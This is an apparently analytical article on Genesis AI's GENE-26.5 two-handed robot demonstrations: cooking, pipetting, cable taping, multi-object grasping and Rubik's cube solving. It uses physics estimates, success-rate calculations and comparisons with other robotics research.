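### Cutting the tomato

Next in the video, one hand turns the tomato while the other cuts it with the knife. A tomato has tough skin around soft flesh, so pressing a blade straight down tends to squash the fruit before the blade gets through the skin. Cooks avoid this by sliding the blade as they press.

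A short energy calculation shows why that works. Suppose that opening the cut takes a fixed amount of energy for each millimetre of depth, which amounts to a force $C$, and ignore friction on the sides of the blade. If the blade slides $s$ millimetres along for every millimetre that it goes down, the downward force $F_d$ and the sliding force $F_s$ together have to supply that energy:

$$F_d + s\,F_s = C$$

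Without friction, the force on the blade points in the direction in which the blade moves, so $F_s = s\,F_d$. Putting this into the first equation gives

$$F_d = \frac{C}{1+s^2}, \qquad F_s = \frac{s\,C}{1+s^2}$$

If $C$ is ten newtons, a blade that goes straight down needs the full ten. A blade that slides two millimetres for each millimetre of depth needs only two newtons downwards, but it also drags the tomato sideways with a force of four newtons. Both cuts take the same total energy, but slicing spreads it over a longer movement, which damages the soft flesh less. A real knife needs more force than this because wet flesh sticks to the blade.

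The other hand has to resist the sideways pull. With the same friction as in the egg example, two fingertips on opposite sides of the tomato would each have to press with four newtons to hold it against a four-newton drag, and wet skin would require more. In the soft-hand experiment, stronger grips dropped fewer objects but deformed more of them, and the limits depended on the material. A paper cup could take up to two newtons, while a plastic cup deformed at one. A tomato is fairly firm when whole but becomes much weaker after a few cuts.

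Turning it is difficult for the same reason. To make dice, a cook has to cut in three directions, first into slices, then into sticks, then into cubes. Between cuts, the holding hand has to turn a stack of slippery slices that only its fingers keep together. The slices slide over each other if it squeezes and fan out if it lets go, and the next cut then produces wedges and scraps instead of cubes. The fingers also have to stay clear of the blade, although a cut would only damage the robot's glove.

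The holding hand must keep still while the blade is in the tomato and can turn the tomato only after the knife has come out. If each hand had its own program, the two programs would need a signal between them to coordinate this. GENE-26.5 produces the movements of both arms and both hands together, so a pause in one hand can be part of the same learned movement as a cut by the other. It is hard to tell from the outside how much the robot relies on seeing the tomato, because a network that had mainly learned the rhythm of cutting and turning would look much the same until something unexpected happened, such as a slice sticking to the knife.

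### Carrying the pieces on the knife

After cutting, the robot uses the knife as a tray to move the food. Genesis AI says the robot reorients the knife against the cutting board, which supports the blade, and then completes the transfer with both hands. The company singles out this moment as representative of the whole run.

Cutting and carrying food with the same knife is difficult because each requires a different grip. For cutting, the edge faces down, so nothing can rest on the blade. For carrying, the blade has to lie flat, which means rolling the handle about a quarter turn. The robot could put the knife down and pick it up again, or turn its whole wrist if the arm has room. It could also try to roll the handle with its fingertips, but they would have to hold up the knife at the same time.

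The robot solves this problem by resting part of the blade on the board. The board then carries some of the knife's weight, so the fingers can loosen a little without dropping it. As the hand moves, the board pushes back on the blade, which turns the handle within the grip. The fingers then tighten again in the new position. Roboticists call this extrinsic dexterity, which means using a surface or gravity to do work that the robot's fingers would otherwise have to do. People often do the same thing, for instance when they tap a stack of papers on a desk to straighten it.

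The blade also has to stay level once it is loaded. If 100 grams of tomato sit 12 centimetres in front of the grip, their weight of about one newton twists the handle downwards with a torque of roughly 0.12 newton-metres. If the front and back of the grip are five centimetres apart, the fingers have to supply an extra 2.4 newtons at each of those points, in opposite directions, to keep the blade level. The pieces begin to slide when the blade tilts more than about 11°, assuming a coefficient of friction of 0.2, which seems reasonable for wet tomato on steel. The second hand helps by pushing the pieces onto the blade and perhaps by steadying them on the way.

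Other robots have similar trouble with loose material. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 model, released in November 2026, swept rubbish into a dustpan with a brush in 52% of attempts, according to 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026). The earlier model had never managed it. The new model closed the lid of a toolbox 93% of the time, but scattered pieces are harder because each can move in a different direction and the robot has to account for all of them. A knife is also narrower than a dustpan and has no rim.

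The robotics company Generalist has shown something close to the knife transfer without specific training. Li (2026), in *Gen1.5模型带来重要进展*, described an experiment with the company's GEN-1.5 model in which researchers taught a robot to sweep toy blocks from a table into a bowl with a brush, then swapped the brush for a dustpan. The robot used its free hand to push the blocks onto the dustpan, lifted it and tipped the blocks into the bowl, though nobody had taught it to use a dustpan in this task. Dry blocks are easier to carry than diced tomato, and a dustpan is the right tool for the job. Still, the Generalist robot worked out a new use of a tool during the task. The Genesis robot had practised its knife transfer, so its video is better evidence of control over a difficult movement than of ingenuity.

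### The smoothie and the straw

The smoothie demonstration also involves liquids. Genesis AI describes it as a long task in which the robot starts from raw ingredients and follows a spoken or written instruction. The steps listed in its press release begin with handling the ingredients, continue through pouring and blending, and end with serving in mid-air with both hands.

A robot can't grasp a liquid, so it can control it only through the container. When the robot tips a jug, the liquid flows slowly at first, then faster, and keeps flowing for a moment after the robot starts to level the jug. If the robot waited for the cup to look full before levelling the jug, it would overfill the cup. Pouring in mid-air is harder than pouring into a cup on a table because both the jug and the cup can move, and a sideways error in either hand spills the smoothie. A thick smoothie makes this a little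 easier because it pours more slowly than water and splashes less.

The company has not published the wording of the language instruction, so the smoothie demonstration shows that the robot can act on language but not necessarily that it can plan a recipe. The network had to work out which ingredient to add first and when to start the blender only if it received a single request to make a smoothie. With a separate request for each step, a person or another program would have done that planning, as in the Rubik's cube video, where outside software sends the moves one at a time.

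The straw flip follows the smoothie and, in contrast to cooking, is difficult because the objects exert so little force on the hand. A plastic straw weighs about a gram or less (around 0.01 newtons), and its wrapper weighs even less, so even a hand with good touch sensors would feel little as it pulled the wrapper off. The soft-hand experiment found that a plastic cup can deform at one newton, and a thin straw would probably crease under much more than that. Cameras do not fully make up for the missing touch. Genesis AI describes the straw and its cover as extremely fragile and translucent, and a translucent wrapper mostly shows the camera what is behind it, along with a few highlights that move with the hand.

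For the final flip, the robot turns the straw end over end in one hand, without putting it down. It could do this by pinching the straw near the middle with two fingers, pushing one end with a third so that it pivots, and catching the other end. The pinch has to be loose enough for the straw to turn but tight enough to hold it. The flip uses the same principle as rolling the knife in the hand, except that no board supports the straw's weight. The company has not given a success rate for either the smoothie or the straw.

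### How often a whole meal would work

According to Particle News, Zhou told Business Insider that most of the cooking steps worked about 90 to 95% of the time, but that cracking the egg with one hand and moving the chopped tomato with the knife worked only about 50 to 60% of the time. Notebookcheck gives the same figures in the body of its article. Its opening summary gives 60 to 70% for difficult tasks, but that appears to be a mix-up with the article's figure for the robot's speed, which is also 60 to 70%.

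Neither outlet reports the number of trials or what counted as a success, and both affect how the results should be interpreted. If the robot had cracked 11 eggs out of 20, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 34% to 74%. One judge might pass a transfer that drops two of 30 tomato cubes, while another might fail it.

These rates can give a rough idea of how often the whole meal would work. Take 20 steps, of which 18 are ordinary and two are hard. Assume that each step succeeds or fails independently, that the robot never tries a step again and that any failure ends the run. The chance of an unbroken run is then the product of the chances for all 20 steps. With the lower rates, that gives

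$$0.90^{18} \times 0.50^2 \approx 0.04$$

and with the higher ones

$$0.95^{18} \times 0.60^2 \approx 0.14$$

The robot would therefore finish the meal between 4% and 14% of the time, or once in roughly seven to 27 attempts. These odds are consistent with a genuine, unedited video. Twenty-seven four-minute runs would take under two hours, not counting cleaning up and fetching more eggs, and most failed runs would end early.

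The 18 ordinary steps lower the robot's success rate about as much as the two hard ones, the egg crack and the transfer. All 18 ordinary steps go right in only 15% of runs at the lower rates and 40% at the higher rates, while both hard steps go right in 25% to 36%. Even if Genesis AI made the two hard steps as reliable as the others, the robot would still complete only 12% to 36% of its meals.

Retries would help far more. If the second attempt at a step is as likely to work as the first, allowing one retry raises the chance of success from 90% to 99%, or from 50% to 75%.

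| Which steps allow one retry | Unbroken run, lower rates | Unbroken run, higher rates |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 14% |
| Only the egg crack and knife transfer | 8% | 28% |
| Only the 18 ordinary steps | 21% | 34% |
| All 20 steps | 47% | 67% |

The third row is probably closer to a real kitchen than the fourth. A robot that misses the salt mill can reach for it again, but one that bursts an egg on the worktop needs another egg and a clean surface before it can retry. Rivière and Denain argue that cooking is particularly hard because its timing makes errors unrecoverable. While a robot is still trying to gather tomato from the board, the eggs in the pan continue to cook.

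To retry, the robot has to notice the failure and know how to continue from the mess. Human recordings could help with both. Li reports that Generalist's models have begun to learn from the repetitions, slips and recoveries that occur naturally in recordings of people at work. Genesis AI's partners wear its glove during their normal jobs, so its data presumably contains many slips too, but the company has not said how often its robot recovers from one. Zhou's figures may also already include second attempts. If so, the table's lower rows count the same retries twice, and the first row is the right one to use.

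Some failures would not end the run. If a failed knife transfer only drops a few cubes on the worktop, the cook can still serve the meal. Leaving the transfer out of the calculation roughly doubles the chance of success, to between 8% and 24%.

Failures may also be less independent than the calculation assumes. In an extreme case, a badly placed camera could ruin all 18 ordinary steps in one run out of ten, while every step succeeded in the other nine. Each step would still have a 90% success rate, but the robot would complete all 18 in 90% of runs instead of 15%. Real failures probably cluster to some extent, which would make the true figure higher than the simple product. But if the company tested each step separately from a tidy starting position, its rates would be too optimistic for a long run, where the robot has to work with the results of its earlier errors.

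Under any reasonable assumptions, these rates fall short of Zhou's claim in the press release that the company was enabling robots to do what only human hands could, "reliably, at scale". If a café ordered 100 of these breakfasts, it would get between four and 14 without any retries. With one retry for every step, it would get 47 to 67, and the staff would have to rescue or throw away the rest. Robots have done much better on simpler work. Ars Technica's *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability* (2026) reported that Generalist's GEN-1 reached 99% on some tasks in April 2026, and Li puts the previous model's average on several simple tasks at 64%.

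The "at scale" part was also a forecast. In November 2026, six months after the release, Genesis AI was still testing robots with customers on a small scale and expected to offer them more widely in 2027, according to 新浪财经's *Genesis AI的CEO：我不明白机器人为什么需要头* (2026). Its partner LG CNS, a South Korean technology company, was to test Eno in manufacturing and logistics.

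## Pipetting, wiring cables and sorting objects

Genesis AI is looking for its first customers in laboratories and factories rather than cafés. In a June 2026 talk, the company presented pipetting as work for pharmaceutical laboratories and cable harnessing as work for industry. It also invited industrial companies to plan the next three to five years with it. The grasping video resembles a warehouse job, in which people sort mixed objects into bins. Customers for any of these three tasks would care about results that are hard to see in a video, such as the exact amount of liquid in a tube.

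### The pipetting run

A pipette is a hand-held pump for measuring out small amounts of liquid. On a common manual pipette, the user sets the volume on a dial, presses a plunger with the thumb to push out some air, dips the tip into the liquid and lets the plunger rise, which draws the liquid in. Pressing the plunger again pushes the liquid out. Only the disposable plastic tip should touch the liquid, so changing the tip between samples prevents cross-contamination.

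Genesis AI singles out two steps of the run as demanding: screwing on the small cap and changing grip before hanging up the pipette. The other entries in this table are based on how the tools work.

| Step | Millimetre precision | Change of grip |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp the pipette | Helpful, because a crooked grip makes later steps harder | No |
| Fit a tip | Yes | No |
| Draw liquid from the beaker | No, the beaker is wide | Only the thumb moves |
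| Fill the tube | Yes, the mouth is narrow | Only the thumb moves |
| Eject the tip | No | The thumb moves to the ejector |
| Screw on the cap | Yes | Yes, several times |
| Press the centrifuge's open button | Yes, the button is small | One finger has to stand clear of the rest |
| Load the tube into the rotor | Yes | Possibly, to let go without tilting the tube |
| Hang the pipette on its rack | Yes | Yes, within one hand |

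Fitting the tip probably has the tightest tolerance. *OSCAR* (Pivin, Champie and colleagues, 2026) describes a laboratory robot that has to position its pipette to within half a millimetre for this step, and in one example it pushes with 25 newtons, roughly the weight of 2.5 kilograms. If GENE-26.5 grips its pipette 20 centimetres above the lower end, a one-degree tilt in the hand would move that end by 3.5 millimetres, so a half-millimetre tolerance allows a tilt of only about a seventh of a degree. A hand is unlikely to pick up a pipette that consistently, so the robot probably has to watch the lower end and correct its aim.

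The push also requires a firm grip. If the coefficient of friction were 0.5, as in the egg example, the fingers and the palm would each have to press with 25 newtons to stop the pipette from sliding up through the hand. That is about 40 times the force each fingertip needed to hold the egg.

The thumb controls how much liquid a manual pipette draws. Most manual pipettes have two stops. The user presses the plunger to the first stop to measure the liquid, and later presses past it, against a stiffer spring, to push out the last drop. The pipette draws too much if the user goes past the first stop too early, and too little if the user doesn't reach it. If the plunger travels 15 millimetres for 200 microlitres (millionths of a litre), stopping one millimetre short loses about 13 microlitres, or nearly 7%. People feel for the stop, but a robot hand without touch sensors would have to detect it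 from how hard the thumb's motor is working or from the joint no longer moving.

Other teams have avoided this problem. Pivin and colleagues found it impractical for their robot to use a standard manual pipette, so they put the mechanism of one into a new housing and drove the piston with a motor. The robot arm in *RoboTrack* (2026) picks up an electronic pipette, but software triggers it over the network. Genesis AI does not say whether its robot used a manual or electronic pipette. If it was manual, the robot's use of its thumb is among the more impressive parts of the video.

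Fingers can turn the cap only part of the way before they have to let go and grip it again. At 60° per twist, one and a half turns would take nine twists. A cap that starts crooked can also jam on the thread and seem tight while the tube still leaks.

The robot nudges the button to open the centrifuge, then places the tube in the rotor. A real run would also need a counterweight, usually a second tube of equal weight on the opposite side, because an unbalanced rotor shakes. Genesis AI mentions neither a counterweight nor starting the machine in its description.

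### Volume and contamination

Genesis AI did not report dispensed volumes or contamination tests for GENE-26.5 in the research post or press release. A laboratory would need both before trusting the robot with an experiment.

The usual way to check a pipette is to dispense water many times and weigh it, since a microlitre of water weighs about a milligram. The international standard for this, ISO 8655, separates two kinds of error. If the target is $V_0$, the average dispensed volume is $\bar V$ and the standard deviation is $s$, then

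$$\text{systematic error} = \frac{\bar V - V_0}{V_0}, \qquad \text{random error} = \frac{s}{\bar V}$$

A pipette's systematic error is about the same each time, so the user can often correct for it. Random error is harder to correct because it changes from one tube to the next.

In *ReBiA*, a tissue-growing robot with a pipette module aimed to dispense 200 microlitres and averaged 200.7 milligrams, while a person averaged 198.1. The robot's average was closer to the target, but its results varied over three times as much as the person's. *PANDA-film* (2026) describes an automated system that measured out ten microlitres, a much harder target, and *RoboCulture* (2025) describes a robot with a purpose-built pipette that measured out ten millilitres. The table treats a milligram as a microlitre and the published spreads as standard deviations.

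| Who or what dispensed | Target | Systematic error | Random error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot in *ReBiA* | 200 µL | +0.4% | 3.0% |
| Person in *ReBiA* | 200 µL | −1.0% | 0.9% |
| System in *PANDA-film* | 10 µL | −3% | 8% |
| Robot in *RoboCulture* | 10 mL | −0.09% | 0.10% |
| GENE-26.5 | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |

People are not especially accurate at pipetting. *Design and Validation of a Pressure-Driven Liquid Metering System* cites a test in which many measurements by ten novices fell outside the permitted tolerances, most often with water at 20 microlitres or less. GENE-26.5 could be useful without matching the best machines, but the video doesn't show whether it would be more accurate than a beginner.

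A robot can also make all the right movements and deliver the wrong amount. In the weighing records for a low-cost robot in *Scalable Low-Cost Laboratory Automation* (2026), one attempt at 100 microlitres delivered nothing, and another delivered 90.6. On film, a shortfall of about nine microlitres would be much harder to spot than an empty tube.

Good results with water don't guarantee good results with other liquids. Many pipettes trap a cushion of air between the piston and the sample, and *Development and validation of automated methods for COVID-19 PCR Master Mix preparation* explains that temperature and thick liquids can make these pipettes less accurate. Technicians then have to tune the machine's speeds and waiting times for each liquid. In *Pitfalls and Inherent Biases in Liquid Handling Robotics*, researchers tuned two robots until all 12 additions of water were within 0.5% of their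 target. When the robots then diluted a stock solution, the results differed from a human analyst's by up to 10%.

A pipette tip that is still wet from washing can carry traces of the last sample. It can also affect the volume dispensed. With a wet tip, the robot in *Scalable Low-Cost Laboratory Automation* dispensed 217 microlitres instead of 200. GENE-26.5 throws its tip away, which is the right procedure, but it fills only one tube, so the run doesn't show whether one sample would get into another. Its fingers also touch the pipette, the cap and the centrifuge, and any of these could spread a spilled drop.

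Even tiny amounts can matter. If a sample held a million copies of a virus's genetic material per microlitre, a droplet of a thousandth of a microlitre would contain 1,000 copies. A PCR test, which multiplies genetic material until there is enough to measure, can detect far fewer. A laboratory could check for contamination by having the robot alternate between tubes of sample and tubes of clean water, then testing the water.

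### Dedicated machines and other laboratory robots

Laboratories that pipette all day already have machines for it, called liquid handlers. A typical one moves a row of tips along rails above a table where every tube and plate has a fixed place. It doesn't need to find or hold a pipette, and some models fill all 96 wells of a standard plate at once. At 20 seconds per well, a robot with a single hand-held pipette would take 32 minutes to fill the same plate.

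These machines are much less flexible. Pivin and colleagues write that most commercial systems suit repetitive, well-defined tasks, and that special reagents and service contracts can cost as much as the equipment. Dedicated systems also need fixtures to do what people do with a second hand. The robotic arm in *Performance of a modular robotic cluster matches skilled human operators* fills a syringe by pulling its plunger while a fixed holder grips the barrel. A robot with two good hands is therefore more likely to work between the machines, closing tubes and carrying them to the centrifuge, than to replace a liquid handler.

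Several teams have measured how well general-purpose robots do such work. In *BioAgent*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) taught a two-armed robot to prepare a cell-culture plate in 20 steps and to wash one in 31, and ran each procedure 50 times. The robot completed 54% of the preparation runs and 40% of the washing runs. When it could retry steps or put misplaced objects back in position, the rates rose to 66% and 58%.

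Their results also offer a check on the cooking run calculation, which multiplied the success rates of separate steps and so assumed that failures were independent. The robot's average success rate for a single skill was 96.9%. Raising that to the 20th power gives 53%, and to the 31st power gives 37%. Both are close to the measured rates without recovery, so the assumption was a good approximation, at least in this laboratory.

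The robot handled the pipette more reliably than it handled small fittings. It picked up the pipette and ejected the tip in all 50 trials of each task, but attached a new tip in only 88% of trials. It tightened a tube cap 84% of the time, even though a capping machine did the turning. GENE-26.5 screws on its cap by hand, which is probably harder.

In a separate set of runs with recovery, four runs completed every step but failed the final checks, so a video of one could easily look like a success. Zhang and colleagues attributed nine of that set's 33 failures to the state of the liquid.

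*FACT* (Cao, Hong and colleagues, 2026) is the closest match to Genesis AI's approach. The team recorded about 2,000 hours of people working in pressure-sensing gloves, trained a flow-matching network on the recordings and some robot data, and fine-tuned it for each task with as few as ten robot recordings and 90 human ones. Their two-handed robot succeeded at laboratory pipetting in 40% of trials, while two competing models never did. It opened a test-tube cap in 80% of trials. It also tried to set the volume on a pipette, a step that Genesis AI doesn't mention, but engaged with the adjustment in only five of ten trials, where it missed the target by an average of 6.4 microlitres.

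Even pressing a button can be difficult for a robot. In *LabDex*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave three models 200 demonstrations of each task on a real arm with a five-fingered hand. The best model switched on a heater in 12% of trials and put a test tube back in its rack in 26%, and none of the three finished the full seven-step procedure. The researchers suggest that the missing sense of touch may explain the trouble with the heater's button. *Pipette* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates of 87% to 100% for opening a centrifuge by its button in simulation, where the gripper only had to enter a trigger zone around the button and didn't have to press it with the right force. Putting a pipette in its rack was much harder even in simulation, with success rates from 0% to 67%.

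GENE-26.5 completes both of those steps and the seven others in a single take. If it can do that regularly, it is well ahead of the robots in these tests, but Genesis AI hasn't given a success rate for pipetting.

### Bundling and taping cables

A wire harness connects a car's battery, computers, sensors, lights and motors. It has a thick trunk of wires, with branches that leave it at set points and end in plastic connectors. Genesis AI calls harnessing a "holy grail task" for the car industry. Machines can cut the wires, strip their ends and attach metal terminals, but people still do much of the arranging and taping.

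Ordinary industrial robots rely on parts being in the positions set in their program, and cables rarely are. It takes six numbers to describe how a rigid box is placed, three for where it is and three for how it is turned. A metre of cable modelled as 20 stiff links takes 44, six for the first link and two for the bend at each of the 19 joints. Ten loose cables take 440, and they can also twist, tangle and spring back when released. The robot can pull a cable into place but can't push it far, because the cable buckles.

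Tape causes different problems. It sticks to the fingers and to itself, and it needs steady tension because loose tape leaves gaps and tight tape can make the bundle too stiff to bend around a corner. If the bundle is one centimetre thick and the tape is 19 millimetres wide and overlaps itself by half, each turn covers 9.5 millimetres, so 30 centimetres of bundle takes about 32 turns and a metre of tape. A hand carrying the roll around the bundle eventually reaches the limit of the wrist's movement. It then has to pass the roll to the other hand or let go and take hold again, without letting the tape go slack.

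Genesis AI's robot avoids some of this difficulty by hanging the gathered cables on stands before it tapes them. The stands hold the bundle up and keep it roughly straight, so the robot can use both hands for the tape.

The company's description covers only part of harness production. It doesn't include branches, protective sleeves or clips for attaching the harness to the car. It also leaves out pushing each terminal into the correct slot of a connector. The slots are often a few millimetres apart, the terminal has to click into place, and a wire in the wrong slot can look correct until somebody tests the circuit. After that, workers still have to feed the harness through the car body and plug it in.

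Researchers often study these jobs separately. They call cables "deformable linear objects", and *ForwardDLO* (2026) studies how two robot arms can bring an unattached one into a chosen shape. *WireCraft* (2026) is a set of simulated tests for industrial cable handling, and it cites separate work on joining connectors during harness installation. In *AssistDLO* (2026), a person steers the robot with help from software. It also cites a study of how to divide work between people and robots at harness stations. A similar division could suit GENE-26.5, with the robot bundling and taping while people fit the connectors.

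Two-armed robots had also worked on harnesses before. *Perception and planning for dual-arm robotic manipulation of multi-deformable linear objects* (Malvido Fresnillo, 2025) presented research on harness assembly at Tampere University in Finland, and Malvido Fresnillo and his colleagues published a two-armed system for branched car harnesses the same year. Genesis AI's video differs in that the same network also cooks and pipettes. Genesis AI has not published how long each bundle takes or how many pass inspection, which would interest a harness maker more.

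### Four objects in one hand

*Grasping a Handful* (2025) distinguishes two ways of filling a hand with objects. In simultaneous grasping, the hand closes on several objects at once, usually with all its joints. In sequential grasping, it picks up one object at a time with some of its joints while the others hold the objects it already has. Genesis AI says the robot in the grasping video "simultaneously grasps" its four objects, but the four different grasps suggest it picked them up one by one and ended up holding them all at once.

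The company does not list the grasps, but a person might do it like this. The ring and little fingers curl around the largest object and press it into the palm. The middle and ring fingers squeeze a thin object between them, and the index and middle fingers do the same with another. The thumb and index fingertip pinch the last object. Each finger has four driven joints, so the first grasp uses eight of the hand's 20 joints, and each later grasp leaves fewer free. The middle and index fingers each help hold two objects, so a small movement to pinch the last object can loosen an earlier one.

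Releasing the objects takes similar control. The robot would probably start with the pinched object, since nothing blocks its way out. The thumb and index fingertip must open while the index finger keeps pressing sideways on the next object. The arm must also keep the hand at a suitable angle, because an object that rests on the fingers when the palm faces up can fall when the palm faces down. If the hand can't release the objects in the order of the bins, the arm has to move back and forth between them.

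Other robots have also grasped multiple objects, and *HANDFUL* (2026) describes the problem as well studied. In *MoDex* (2026), Lu, Liu and colleagues trained a single network to pick up three objects in turn with one hand, and tested it in simulation and on a real robot. Cao and colleagues' robot succeeded at its own multi-object grasp in 40% of trials. Genesis AI has not given a success rate for its version.

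A two-fingered gripper that carries one object at a time needs four loaded trips to move four objects. The hand moves all four in one, which saves 75% of the loaded trips.

The saving in time is smaller because the hand still has to pick up and release every object. Let $c$ be the time to cross between the objects and the bins, and $h$ the time for a short move from one object or bin to the next. If both robots finish back where they started, the gripper makes eight crossings. The hand makes two crossings and six short moves. If it also needs $e$ extra seconds to handle each object, it is faster overall when

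$$2c + 6h + 4e < 8c, \quad \text{or} \quad e < 1.5\,(c-h)$$

If a crossing takes 1.5 seconds, a short move 0.5, a grasp 1 and a release 0.5, the gripper needs 18 seconds to move all four objects. A hand that grasped and released as quickly would need 12 seconds, but one that took twice as long to do both would also need 18. Awkward grasps between the fingers could easily take twice as long.

The hand's value therefore depends much on how far the robot has to carry the objects. On a packing line with the bins beside the objects, a fast gripper may well be quicker, and a gripper that can load a tray can carry far more than four objects at once. But if a robot without a tray has to drive for ten seconds between a shelf and the bins, the hand can take up to 14 seconds longer than a gripper on each object and still finish the job sooner.

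## Solving the Rubik's cube with two hands

Solving a Rubik's cube has little practical use for a robot compared with pipetting in a laboratory, but roboticists have used it as a test since at least the 1990s because it takes a long series of accurate movements and anyone can see whether the robot succeeded. In Genesis AI's demonstration, a separate program works out the solution and GENE-26.5 handles the cube.

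### Choosing the moves

A standard cube has about 43 quintillion arrangements, but a computer can easily find a solution. Mathematicians have proved that any arrangement can be solved in 20 turns or fewer, counting a half turn of a face as one turn, and free software quickly finds solutions close to that length. The best-known method, Herbert Kociemba's two-phase algorithm, first looks for turns that bring the cube into a much smaller set of arrangements, all solvable with half turns of four faces and any turns of the other two. It then searches within that set for a solution.

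Genesis AI does not name its solver. It says that the solver issues commands "on the fly", that software translates them into language instructions, and that the model carries them out. The reasoning about the puzzle took place in the solver, although Genesis AI wrote in its press release that the cube requires "high-speed reasoning".

Other teams divide the work in the same way. In *Learning to Solve a Rubik's Cube with a Dexterous Hand* (2019), a solver planned the moves for a simulated hand, which had learned to rotate the whole cube and to turn one layer. According to Российская газета's *Робот-собака собрал кубик Рубика за девять минут* (2026), a Swiss four-legged robot also relied on a separate algorithm for the moves when it solved a 4.6-kilogram cube with its feet in nine minutes.

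### From a move to the fingers

To choose a move such as R, the standard notation for a clockwise quarter turn of the right face, the solver needs to know where all the colours are. Genesis AI does not explain how the solver gets this information. A camera sees at most three faces at once, and the hands cover parts of those. But software that knows the arrangement before a turn only has to work out which of the 12 possible quarter turns (six faces, two directions) happened, if any.

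The translating software then turns R into a sentence, perhaps "turn the right face clockwise". GENE-26.5 uses this sentence, the camera images and the joint positions to generate a movement for both arms and hands, with the same flow matching as in its other tasks. The left hand might hold the left and middle layers while the right hand grips the right layer and rolls its wrist by 90°. The press release mentions "precise wrist control", which suggests that the wrists do much of the turning. The right hand then lets go and rolls back for the next turn. If the left hand is covering the next face, the right hand has to take the cube first.

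Genesis AI calls the solver's commands "closed-loop", which normally means that each command depends on the cube's actual state. Suppose a solution has 20 turns, and on the seventh the hand turns the right face by 180° instead of 90°. A robot following a fixed list would finish with a scrambled cube even if it made the other 13 turns correctly. With feedback, the software would detect the error and the solver would correct it by adding one turn in the opposite direction.

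The solver can't correct every mistake, because it works only with completed turns. If a face stops at 70°, the fingers have to finish the turn or undo it before the solver's next move is valid. If the robot drops the cube, a new list of moves won't help until the robot or a person picks it up.

In *FINGR* (Liang, Peng and colleagues, 2026), feedback helped a one-handed robot solve all ten scrambled 2×2×2 cubes, a simpler version of the puzzle with two layers in each direction. The robot failed at four of the 185 planned turns it attempted. After these failures, the software checked the cube again, realigned it where necessary and planned a new sequence of turns. Without these corrections, up to four of the ten solves could have failed. Genesis AI has not reported how often its robot needed a correction.

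### Why turning a face is hard

A Rubik's cube jams easily. The top layer and the right face share a row of three pieces. If the robot leaves the right face crooked, that row is crooked too, and part of it sticks into the path of the top layer. On a standard cube, 5.7 centimetres wide, an error of 2° moves the end of the row by about a millimetre, and 10° moves it by about five. A real cube tolerates small errors because its pieces have rounded edges and often snap back into line. Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) simulated a cube with perfectly sharp edges for *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, but it jammed so readily that they had to bevel the pieces by 1.4 millimetres.

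One hand must also hold two layers still while the other turns the third, as Yang, Lancaster and colleagues (2022) explain in *Benchmarking Robot Manipulation with the Rubik's Cube*. If the holding hand touches only one layer, the middle one may turn as well, and if it touches all three, nothing can turn. Each layer is 1.9 centimetres thick, so the hands have to be accurate to less than a centimetre.

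Keeping the cube steady in the air takes a firm grip. If turning a face needs a torque of 0.1 newton-metres (an illustrative figure), two fingertips on opposite sides of the face each have to push with about 1.8 newtons. The other hand has to resist the same torque, or the whole cube will turn in its grip. A cube of about 90 grams weighs only 0.9 newtons, so a grip just firm enough to support its weight may be too weak to stop it from turning.

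Two hands on the same object can also work against each other. If the turning hand rotates about a line five millimetres from the centre of the face, a quarter turn would move the face seven millimetres sideways while the other hand holds the cube in place, so the fingers have to give way or slip. *Baxter Solves the Rubik's Cube* (Katabarwa, 2019) reports this problem with the two-armed robot Baxter. Each arm adjusted for the other's error until the errors became unmanageable and a person had to step in.

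Small errors build up over a long solution. Yang and colleagues tested a two-armed PR2 robot that looked at the cube once and then assumed every movement had gone to plan. After five turns, its estimate of the cube's position was largely wrong. It completed 20 turns once, but could not complete even ten turns five times in a row. When it used sensors on its grippers to find the cube again before each grasp, it completed 20 turns five times in a row and 100 turns once.

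### OpenAI's one-handed robot

Genesis AI presents its demonstration as a follow-up to OpenAI's 2019 work, in which Akkaya and colleagues solved a cube with a single five-fingered hand. They used Kociemba's solver to choose the moves and said that sensing and control were the real problem. Their network learned to turn only the top face, so the hand had to flip the whole cube to bring any other face to the top before turning it.

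The network learned by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error guided by a score. It practised entirely in simulation, for the equivalent of about 13,000 years. It gained points for getting closer to the next goal and five more for reaching it, and it lost 20 for dropping the cube.

A network trained on only one simulated cube may rely on quirks of the simulation, so the researchers varied the conditions during training. They began with a single setting and widened the range of a property, such as friction or size, whenever the network performed well at the edge of the current range. By the end, the simulated cubes ranged from 49 to 66 millimetres across, and gravity ranged from about 60% to 140% of its real strength.

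To test the real hand, the researchers had the robot scramble a solved cube, which they considered equivalent to solving a scrambled one and easier to set up. The full sequence had 26 quarter turns and 17 flips, and they ran it ten times with each version of the system. They also counted how often the robot got at least halfway, which they equated with solving a cube that needs 15 quarter turns.

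| How the best network sensed the cube | Easier scramble, 15 quarter turns | Harder scramble, 26 quarter turns |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras, plus sensors inside the cube | 60% | 20% |
| Cameras alone | 20% | 0% |

Very few arrangements need as many as 26 quarter turns, so 20% is a pessimistic figure for an ordinary scramble. It is also based on only two successes in ten attempts, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 51%. The individual steps were much more reliable than the overall rate suggests, because the full sequence had 43 of them. A robot that succeeded at each step 96% of the time would complete all 43 only about 17% of the time.

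The results with cameras alone were worse partly because it is hard to see how far a face has turned. An ordinary cube's centre stickers look the same after every quarter turn, so the researchers cut a corner off each one. Even then, their best vision network misjudged the top face's angle by about 14° on real images, while the sensors inside the other cube were off by about 6° on average.

When the robot turned the wrong face, it usually turned that face back and carried on without a new command from the solver. It could still perform several turns and flips when the researchers put a rubber glove on the hand, tied some of its fingers together or prodded the cube with a toy giraffe.

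### What the second hand changes

Genesis AI's robot had to coordinate more than OpenAI's single robot hand did, but it probably had an easier time gripping the cube. Genesis AI writes that using two hands makes the challenge "even more demanding", and the arms do have to cooperate and pass the cube from one hand to the other without the robot losing track of it. But one hand can hold the cube while the other turns it, whereas OpenAI's hand had to do both with the same five fingers. Most people also find a cube much harder to solve with one hand than with two.

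| | OpenAI, 2019 | GENE-26.5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hands | One | Two |
| Training | Trial and error in simulation | Human recordings, then practice data from the robot |
| Form of each command | Target positions for the cube and its faces | A sentence |
| Sensing the cube | Cameras, with or without sensors inside the cube | Not described |
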